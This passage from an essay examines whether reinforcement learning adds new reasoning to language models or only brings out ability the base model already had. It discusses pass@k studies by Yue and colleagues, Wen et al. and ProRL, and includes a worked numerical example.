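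Their example of the agent that reasons like people of a thousand years ago is the hardest to answer. An agent with only those people's writings would lack the measurements that later overturned their physics, and as with the diaries about tea and sleep, more thought can't always replace a missing experiment. Relativity is different because Einstein worked mostly from results others had already published. So text alone might be enough for some great discoveries, but nothing yet shows that training on it would produce one.

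### Why the results of 2026 don't settle the question

By 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* cites the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An AI system made progress on it by applying an idea from another part of mathematics. The essay repeats a distinction that Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, draws between grinding out a long proof, connecting existing ideas and constructing a new theory. The unit distance result connected existing ideas, as one would hope from a model trained on text from every field.

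This may not come from reading alone, because the strongest systems also practise on problems with checkable answers, use tools such as programming languages and train on solutions that other models wrote. Each of these can supply information that no human author did. Suppose a system writes a million attempted proofs and a checking program accepts one. Identifying that proof takes about 20 bits of information, which come from the checker. Training the model on the accepted proof then makes it more likely to write similar ones. Much the same applies to coding, because a program can be run to see whether it works.

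To learn how much the text contributed, one would compare the final system with its own base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, then

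pass@k for that problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose half the problems in a test are easy and half are hard. The base model solves an easy one 30 per cent of the time and a hard one 1 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves an easy one 90 per cent of the time and never solves a hard one. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 45 per cent of the problems and the base model 15.5 per cent. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 50 per cent and the base model 96 per cent.

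In mathematics, programming and questions about images, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. The trained models' solutions were mostly ones the base model was already reasonably likely to produce. They concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time mainly made a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. Training on solutions written by a stronger model could add new reasoning.

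### Does practice add ability or bring it out?

Lucky guesses are one problem with counting a single success in many attempts. If the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses will probably include it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) therefore counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that measure, the trained model kept an advantage even with many attempts. But guessing can't fully explain the earlier result, because a program that passes its tests is very hard to write by luck.

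The amount of practice may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer than was usual and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it could solve some problems that its base model could not, no matter how many attempts the base model had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. For at least some tasks, this limits Yue and colleagues' conclusion to shorter training. AlphaGo Zero had already become highly skilled at Go through practice alone.

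The two positions are closer than they sound. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the base model could already produce almost any proof, as could random typing. The important difference is how many attempts it would take. If practice raises the chance of solving a problem from one in four to one in two, it has made an existing ability more reliable. If the chance started at one in a billion, the ability was technically already there, but it was no use to anyone who wanted the proof, because the base model would have needed about a billion attempts to find it.

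The more reinforcement learning merely brings out what the base model already had, the more the final system's achievements are due to its earlier training. Yue and colleagues' result, which people often cite as a limit on AI, would then be evidence that the base models had learned more from prediction than their usual answers revealed. But it wouldn't show that they had learned it from human text alone, because the base versions of the Qwen2.5 models, which featured heavily in these experiments, were trained partly on mathematics and code that other models had generated.
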